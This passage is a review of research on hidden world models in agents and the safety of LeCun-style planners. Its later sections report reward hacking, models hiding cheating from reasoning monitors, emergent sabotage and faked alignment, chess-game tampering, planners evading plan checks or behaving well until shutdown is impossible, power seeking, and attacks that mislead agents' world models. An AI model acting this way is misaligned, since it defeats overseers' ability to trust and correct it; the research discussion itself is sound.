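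Real agents may not meet the regret bound for all long goals. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that an imperfect agent with a fixed, memoryless policy will miss any given bound on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore examine one transition at a time, using goals whose success depends on that transition alone. An agent that does well on these goals must have an accurate estimate of that transition's probability, though it may be badly wrong about transitions its plans never use. The procedure needs the true probability as an input, so it can certify only estimates of transitions that someone has already measured.

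*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state. When agents act partly at random, the proof requires the allowed failure rate, δ, to be below one half, because an agent allowed a higher rate could answer every question by tossing a coin.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler questions are enough for an agent that doesn't act at random. The researcher could ask the robot to choose between two goals, opening the door r times in a row or failing to open it once. If p is 0.7, three openings in a row have a 34% chance and one failure has a 30% chance, so a perfect agent chooses the openings. Four in a row have only a 24% chance, so it chooses the failure. From these two answers, the researcher can tell that p is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

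The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve a goal without noticing, and after the first action it can do no better than move at random. It needs to know only the transition probabilities. If the goals referred to the agent's observations, an agent that couldn't tell any states apart wouldn't need to know those probabilities. The extension therefore has little bearing on a robot whose instructions concern what its cameras show.

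A robot that can't see everything does have to remember things. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider environments that look the same at some point but require different actions there. Suppose a robot works in two kitchens with identical taps, one of which turns left and the other right. They prove that if the robot does nearly as well as possible in both kitchens, its memory when it reaches the tap must differ between them. But the robot could meet this requirement by remembering a single fact, such as which door it came through, which is much less than a model of the kitchen.

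Yamin and colleagues show that recovering the effects of actions becomes possible if the memory also lets the agent estimate values for goals that depend on what happens at the next step. For example, if the agent gets a reward of 1 when the door is open one step later, the value of pushing is the probability that the door opens. This gives some support to Shane Gu's description of goal-conditioned value functions as world models.

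### A model the agent may never consult

The theorem from Richens and colleagues concerns what a finished policy contains, regardless of how the agent learned it. If every general agent contains a world model, then a model-free method that produced a general agent would also have produced a world model. This doesn't fully support their conclusions that there is "no model-free path to general agents" and that the theorem removes a key motivation for model-free methods.

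The theorem shows that an agent can't handle every long goal in a complicated world without learning how that world works. It doesn't show whether an agent learns this faster from prediction or from reward, or whether a separate module makes it easier.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan. In principle, the robot at the door could use a huge table listing the right first movement for every possible pair of goals. A researcher could work out p from the table, even though the robot never calculates p or imagines a push. A table that covered every long goal would be impossibly large, so a real agent would need some shortcut, but the theorem doesn't require the shortcut to be planning. Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it plans.

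### Plans in Sokoban and chess

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned the game in 250 million steps of model-free training. The agent, of a type called DRC, updates its internal state three times before each move. DRC agents have outperformed MuZero at Sokoban.

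The researchers used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a given fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both did far better than similar probes given only the board, so the network's activity already encoded much of what the agent was going to do.

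Combining the predictions for all the squares gave a map of the agent's planned route. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one puzzle the agent started with one route, found that it was blocked and replaced it with a longer one. The researchers then altered the parts of the network's state that represented the plan, and the agent formed and carried out the plan they had chosen.

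This meets the definition of planning fairly well, since the agent considers routes, rejects bad ones and acts on the result. However, the evidence that it evaluates routes consists mostly of examples, and the conditions were favourable. Sokoban's rules are simple and the whole board is visible. The network's internal layout also matches the board square by square, which makes a plan easier to represent and to find.

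Chess is a harder test. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that uses tree search, but its policy network can also choose moves without search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) tested this network on 22,500 puzzles that it could solve but a weaker version could not.

For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered position, for example by adding or removing a piece, that changed which move the network rated highest. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced its activity at one square with the activity from the altered one. This had an unusually large effect at the square where the player's second move would land. In one of the middle layers, the average effect there was equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The largest average effect at an ordinary square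 was equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

They also found a connection that carries information from the square of that later move to the square of the first one. Its strength is a single number, one of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero had an effect at least as large as cutting the probability the network gives the correct move from 50% to 18%. A probe could read the player's best following move from the network with 92% accuracy.

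The network therefore looks ahead in some positions, but the experiment doesn't show how often, because the researchers chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely. The network also seems to find the solutions to some puzzles partway through its calculation and then abandon them. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines these "forgotten" puzzles and attributes the failures to learned habits that override the look-ahead.

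Leela is also weaker evidence than the Sokoban agent about model-free learning, because its policy network, like AlphaZero's, is trained to reproduce the results of searches that use the exact rules of chess. The Leela finding is more relevant to LeCun's reactive mode, in which a policy learns from a planner's output. It suggests that such a policy can keep some of the planner's ability to look ahead.

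### The board inside Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Kenneth Li and colleagues, 2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small language model trained to predict the next move in written records of Othello, a board game in which players capture discs by surrounding them. Its training was self-supervised, with no rewards or planner to copy, and it was never given a board or the rules. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, it proposed an illegal move only about once in 10,000 predictions.

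The researchers trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's activity. The best probes misclassified only 1.7% of squares, whereas probes of an untrained network misclassified a quarter. The researchers then changed the activity until the probe's output showed one disc in a different colour. After the change, the model's list of legal moves contained an average of only 0.12 errors for the altered board, compared with 2.68 before. A model that had merely memorised common sequences of moves should not have matched the altered board in this way. The method worked even for positions that no legal game could reach.

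The model therefore uses its internal board to make predictions. But a board describes only the present state, and Richens and colleagues don't count such descriptions as world models. Othello-GPT must also encode something about how moves change the board, since it has to compute which discs each move captures. However, it doesn't compare moves to see which would win, because its training rewarded only correct predictions.

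### Good directions from a bad map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that a network can make excellent predictions without learning a coherent world model. They trained language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. Given a new starting point and destination, the models produced valid routes almost every time.

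The researchers tested whether the models had learned the street map. If two routes end at the same junction, the same turns should be possible afterwards. A model trained on the shortest routes allowed the same turns after both routes in about a tenth of cases, and one trained on random routes did so in about half. When the researchers reconstructed the maps implied by the models' directions, they found streets that don't exist, including some that would have to pass over others. Without an accurate map, the shortest-route model also handled detours badly. Its success rate fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds when the researchers forced it to take a detour at 1% of turns.

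Both these results and the theorem of Richens and colleagues indicate that good performance on a narrow set of goals is poor evidence of an accurate model. The models could reach a great many destinations, but "get to this address" is a goal of depth one, for which the theorem guarantees nothing. The shortest-route model lacked the wider competence needed to cope with detours.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets and searched for the formula that best described its answers. The formula was nothing like Newton's law of gravity, and it changed from one group of solar systems to another. Leading language models of the time, given examples of the forces, didn't recover the law either, though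 it was certainly in their training data.

The same study also qualifies the Othello result. When such networks learned a new task, they tended to treat two boards as equivalent if the boards allowed the same next moves, even when the discs were in different places. A network can therefore represent the whole board but still rely mainly on the parts its original task required.

The orbit test is perhaps weaker evidence against learned world models than it sounds. An undisturbed planet follows an ellipse, so its past positions are enough to predict its future ones. Newton's law becomes necessary when something changes, such as a rocket firing its engine, and the training data contained no such events. An agent has to predict the effects of its own actions, so its training is more likely to make the law useful.

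Ziming Liu and colleagues revisited the problem in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) and found that the network's design mattered a great deal. When they had a network predict continuous coordinates instead of tokens and added noise to its inputs during training, it learned to fit ellipses. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, so that it could no longer fit a curve to a long history, it learned to represent the forces. The failure that Vafa and colleagues found is therefore not a fixed limit of such networks. But Liu and colleagues knew which law they were looking for, and developers training a household robot have no known law to guide them. The language models in the 2025 test are also several generations old, so their failure is weak evidence about today's models.

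### How much of the contrast remains?

These findings are evidence that a model-free agent can do more than react. The Sokoban agent has no separate world model and learned from reward, yet it compares possible routes before it moves. "Model-free" describes how people built and trained an agent, so an agent with that label may still have learned to plan.

The most important remaining practical difference is probably how much experience learning takes. The Sokoban agent needed 250 million steps to learn to plan in a game whose rules fit in a few sentences. A separate model could probably learn how boxes move from a tiny fraction of that experience, although model-free agents that also train on prediction, such as BBF and NASDAQ, share some of this advantage.

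Changing the goal is also easier with a separate model. V-JEPA 2-AC needs only a photograph of the new goal, while the Sokoban agent always plans for the one goal it was trained on. Language models are less affected by this limitation because they accept new goals as text.

A separate model is also easier to correct. If a street closes, the developer of a route planner can delete one link from its map, and every later route will avoid that street. Nobody knows which numbers to change in a network like the taxi model, so its developers would have to train it on new trips. They would also struggle to predict which routes would fail. Engineers can check a separate model by comparing its predictions with what happens, but checking a hidden one requires probes designed for that network or a very large number of carefully chosen questions.

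For Vendrov's question, a system shouldn't count as model-based just because it has learned a hidden world model. If it did, Othello-GPT would qualify, and so might every capable language model. Their success would then be credited to LeCun's architecture, which was meant to replace them.

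## What would the answer change for AI safety?

If LeCun's design became dominant, engineers could in principle check what an agent expected to happen before it acted. That would help prevent accidents, but it would not give the agent good goals. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that nobody knows how to write goals that would keep a powerful agent of this kind under control. Model-free training has a similar problem, though language models may have avoided the worst of it so far because they learned mainly by imitating people.

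In *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, Vendrov concluded that the plans of LeCun's proposed agent would be easier to inspect, that most of its safety-relevant properties would emerge from the interaction of its parts, and that coordination among the people deploying such agents would matter more.

### Can anyone read the plan?

A planner of LeCun's type chooses an action because its world model predicts a result that scores well on its objective function. If engineers can decode the predicted states, they can check whether a plan leads to disaster and, if so, block it before the agent acts. Vendrov concedes that a sufficiently powerful agent could learn to predict this check and evade it.

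One commenter objected that the world model would still be a "big old pile of vectors", no more readable than any other network. Vendrov replied that decoding a predicted state may be hard but should be much easier than working out from a policy network what the agent is trying to do. That seems right, because engineers would know which numbers represent the predicted state. With the Sokoban agent, researchers first had to find out whether the network contained a plan.

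A world model's forecasts are harder to read when it predicts embeddings, though. Engineers can train a network to translate a JEPA's forecasts into pictures or words, but that network can't restore a pedestrian the encoder left out. World models that are fast enough for planning may therefore be harder to read than slower ones.

The meaning of the numbers can also drift as the world model learns. A commenter on Byrnes's critique of the design, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), suggested slowing the learning so that the translating networks, and people, could keep up. The most abstract parts of the model might then stay nearly fixed for five years, but the planner would adapt more slowly when the world changes.

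### Will the world model stay a world model?

Inspection also depends on the decision being made in the planner. Suppose engineers trained the world model partly to reduce the agent's penalties, as well as to predict. Forecasting a skid adds a penalty, so the model could improve its training score by forecasting fewer skids. It could also exaggerate the danger of every route except one, which the planner would then pick. An inspector would see a sensible comparison of routes, even though the model's predictions had already determined the choice.

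LeCun doesn't explicitly say that engineers should train all the modules together. Vendrov expects some joint training anyway, since the configurator has to learn to adjust the other modules. LeWorldModel learns only from prediction, whereas MuZero trains its model on rewards, values and the policy together. So developers can keep a world model purely predictive, at least in a small system, but they may get better performance if they don't.

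Some commenters worried about mesa-optimisers, which are parts of a network that training has turned into planners with their own goals. One argued that a system that already has a planner has little need for another. Another replied that every module might do its job better by optimising something. Byrnes thinks such failures are unlikely in this kind of agent and that engineers could guard against them. Byrnes expects a simpler failure, in which every module does its labelled job and the agent makes and carries out a harmful plan.

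### Testing and coordination

Vendrov's second conclusion is that simulations and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour would matter more than changes to the architecture or the training. In LeCun's design, most of the system's intelligence goes into accurate prediction, while its drives are simple, so its builders can't tell in advance whether the combination will behave safely. Vendrov compares this to self-driving cars, whose parts engineers can understand and debug separately, but which still need enormous amounts of testing in varied conditions.

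A commenter called this "unduly pessimistic" because developers choose the drives, the training data and the environment. Vendrov replied to someone else that people would probably have to give up on ensuring good intentions and rely instead on tests and on a supervising process that turns the agent off if its plans look suspicious.

In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (2026), Byrnes points out that a capable planner could foresee that people will switch it off if it misbehaves, and could behave well until people can no longer do so. This requires no special malice, only ordinary foresight. Good behavior in tests is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a capable planner than for a weak one.

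Third, Vendrov thinks that catastrophe would depend mostly on how much power the people who deploy an agent give it, how long they let it plan and how well they check its plans. By a rule of thumb from computer engineering, each extra "nine" of reliability costs ten times as much. If catching 99% of dangerous plans cost $1 million, catching 99.999% would cost $1 billion. A company that skipped the expense would have a large advantage, so everyone would have to agree to pay it.

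A commenter countered that what matters most by far is whether the agent is trying to cause a catastrophe. The two views are compatible, because the checks matter more when the agent's goals are less reliable. If giving agents good goals took few resources, agreement would be much easier to reach.

### Is the agent a utility maximiser?

Another comment thread on *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* began with the claim that the agent is a utility maximiser and so dangerous by default. A utility maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected score on one fixed scale. Staying switched on and gaining resources help raise the score on almost any scale, a tendency known as instrumental convergence.

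Vendrov replied that the configurator keeps changing the costs, so the agent needn't judge outcomes on one fixed scale. Its choices could even be inconsistent enough to exploit. If it paid £1 to swap tea for coffee under the costs set in the morning, and £1 to swap back under those set in the afternoon, it would end up with its original tea and £2 less. The commenter agreed but said the agent still calculates expected costs whenever it acts, which may be enough to make it seek power.

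The commenter probably has the better argument about long plans. Losing £2 a day doesn't make an agent safe, and being switched off would still count as a bad outcome for an agent in the middle of a year-long project. How far ahead an agent plans matters more than whether it meets the formal definition. V-JEPA 2-AC plans only one small movement ahead, so gaining power wouldn't help it.

### LeCun's guardrails

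LeCun would build safety into the objective. The slides of *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) call for systems that can plan "yet are steerable and safe". In remarks quoted by Crest Africa, he proposes to hard-wire AI systems so that they can act only to complete the objectives people give them, "subject to guardrails". These would include submission to humans, empathy, and simpler rules such as "don't run people over". His company, AMI Labs, also describes planning "subject to safety guardrails" in a statement reproduced in Conffab's *AMI Labs*.

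One way to write this is

minimise Σ C(sₜ), subject to G(sₜ) ≤ g at every step

Here sₜ is the predicted state at step t, C is the cost for the task, G measures danger, and g is the most danger allowed. A designer could instead add a penalty for danger to the cost, but then other goals can outweigh it. If hitting someone adds 100 to the cost and each second of delay adds 1, a planner will accept a 1% risk of a collision to save two seconds, because the expected penalty is 1 and the delay would add 2. A firm limit of 0.1% on the risk of a collision would rule out that path however much time it saved.

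LeCun regards the rest as engineering. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports his comparison with aircraft, which careful design and regulation have made safe. In October 2026 he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Later that month, in Seoul, he said that recent security incidents involving AI agents had mainly exposed flaws in existing protections, which better architecture and safety engineering could control, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026). He also considers the alternative worse, arguing in a lecture reported by Brown University (2026) that an agent that can't predict the consequences of its actions "might be dangerous".

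This is convincing for machines built for narrow tasks. Waymo's cars already block trajectories that risk a collision. Engineers can measure the distance to a pedestrian, but nobody has a comparable measure of submission or empathy.

### When the predictor is wrong

Even a well-chosen limit applies only to predicted states. If the world model estimates a 0.05% risk of collision when the real risk is 5%, the dangerous path passes the check.

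Searching through many plans makes this worse. Suppose that 1% of V-JEPA 2-AC's 8,000 candidate plans for a movement were harmful and that the check missed one harmful plan in 1,000. If the errors were independent, at least one harmful plan would pass the check in about one decision in 13. The planner would choose that plan whenever it looked best for the task.

An attacker can cause such errors on purpose. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) studied world models that predict how a computer will respond to an AI agent's commands. An agent can consult such a model before running a risky command. For some categories of attack, the models mispredicted the result up to 95% of the time, which could lead an agent to approve harmful commands or leak private information.

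The check can also fail without an attacker. In one example, the model simulates a computer on which a setting points to a project folder. On the real machine the setting is missing, so a routine clean-up deletes system files. Imgrund and colleagues argue that some of these weaknesses are fundamental, since no model can capture every detail of the machine it imitates and some programs behave differently each time they run.

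The 95% comes from tests of text-based models, so it doesn't carry over to a robot with a JEPA. But the robot's check on predicted outcomes would also be only as good as its predictor. On a computer, engineers can often run a command in a disposable copy of the system instead of relying on a prediction, but they have no such copy of the kitchen where a household robot works.

### The drives nobody knows how to write

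Even if its predictions were perfect, an agent built to LeCun's design would be only as good as its intrinsic cost, the hard-wired part that scores how bad each state is. LeCun suggests including equivalents of pain, hunger and curiosity, and social drives such as pleasure in human company and in other people's joy. Byrnes argues that drives like pain, hunger and curiosity work against human control, and that nobody knows how to build the social ones.

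An agent with a drive to keep its battery charged has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to charge it. It might charm its owners or find a way to recharge without permission. Removing this drive wouldn't solve the problem, because useful goals such as designing a better solar cell also give an agent reasons to gain resources and avoid interference. Curiosity gives it such reasons too, and the agent may not learn well without it.

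LeCun's paper describes the social drives in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how they would be built. People might watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is happy or in pain. Engineers would then train a network to predict the ratings, freeze it, and use its output as part of the intrinsic cost.

Such a network would be reliable only for scenes similar to those that people had rated, and the planner would search for high-scoring scenes regardless of why they scored well. Byrnes imagines an agent that learns that films of happy people satisfy the drive, then edits the films until odd textures score higher than any real person could. The critic, which estimates future costs, is a second source of error when the agent considers plans unlike anything it has tried.

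A commenter objected that the intrinsic cost would receive the world model's abstract description of a scene, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might reduce the first error but doubted that it would remove it, and he thought the ratings could become harder to collect. For example, if someone feels physically well but is distressed, the right rating depends on which of those facts the numbers in the description represent.

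LeCun's paper is a broad outline that leaves many parts unfinished, including how the AI would come to have a good attitude to people. Byrnes argues that a plan to create a new intelligent species should not treat this as a detail for later. He thinks a solution probably exists, since human brains also plan and learn from reward, and people are often kind.

### A threat model, and why language models behave better

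Byrnes had described the danger more generally in *My AGI Threat Model* (2021). The agent it describes has a human-written reward function, and a world model, value function and planner that all keep learning after release. Byrnes expects most researchers to improve the learning parts while leaving the reward function simple.

The reward may then differ from what people want, and the value function may differ from the reward. For example, if the agent has lost reward for lying only when someone caught it, the penalty fits "don't lie" and "don't get caught lying" equally well. The agent's values can also shift years later, when it learns new concepts and has to reinterpret an old goal. Meanwhile, more and more groups become able to build such agents, and even a developer who can reproduce the bad behaviour may not know how to fix it.

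Today's language models mostly don't behave like this. Byrnes argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that an AI can achieve difficult things in two ways. It can search for whatever actions bring about a desired result, as planners and reinforcement learners do, or it can imitate skilled people. Byrnes thinks searching leads to ruthlessness unless the objective rules it out, while imitation copies people's restraint along with their skill, and that language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation. On this view, model-based and model-free agents are dangerous for the same reason, and the important difference is between these agents and systems that imitate people.

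Commenters objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language models' training, and that a system built on imitating humans might keep human-like goals as it improves. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes maintains that most of the models' ability still comes from imitation.

Byrnes also predicts that imitation can't take a system far beyond human knowledge, so developers will eventually turn to a more ruthless kind of AI. In 2026, language models proved mathematical results that no person had proved, which is evidence against a simple version of that prediction. Byrnes's own test is harder to pass, because language models sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years would have to build up new sciences, as humanity did.

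### What rewards teach a language model

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argued that future systems trained like the leading models could learn to deceive people for higher reward, and could acquire harmful goals that persist in new situations. The first step is reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task. GRPO doesn't distinguish reward hacking from real success. If one of eight programs tricks the tests and the other seven fail, that program gets the same advantage as a correct solution would have.

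In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI describe seeing this happen during training. Their model learned, for example, to make a program exit before it could fail the tests.

A model that learns to cheat on some tasks can also start to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about possible cheats, then trained it on real coding tasks where the cheats worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also sometimes sabotaged safety research and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable there, it still cheated but mostly didn't develop these other behaviours. So what a model learns from a reward seems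 to depend partly on how it interprets the rewarded behaviour, which fits Byrnes's point that the same history of rewards can produce different values.

Models also exploit loopholes after training. Palisade Research found that reasoning models told to beat a strong chess engine often tampered with the game instead. According to a comment on *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, Palisade calls this specification gaming and reserves "reward hacking" for loopholes exploited during training. The chess result doesn't show that training rewards caused the tampering.

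### Reading the reasoning instead

Unlike LeCun's agent, language models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary words, which inspectors can read. Baker and colleagues had a second model read that reasoning, and it caught far more cheating than a monitor that saw only the actions. But when they penalised the first model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. Developers who want to keep detecting cheating this way have to avoid penalising models for writing about it.

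The written reasoning may also leave out what determined the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in questions, and the models they tested usually didn't mention the hint when they had used it. A planner's predicted states have an advantage here because the planner does choose by comparing them, unless the world model has already determined the choice.

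That advantage lasts only while the agent is planning. LeCun expects agents to turn practised plans into a fast reactive policy. An agent acting from that policy would produce no plan or explanation for an inspector to read.
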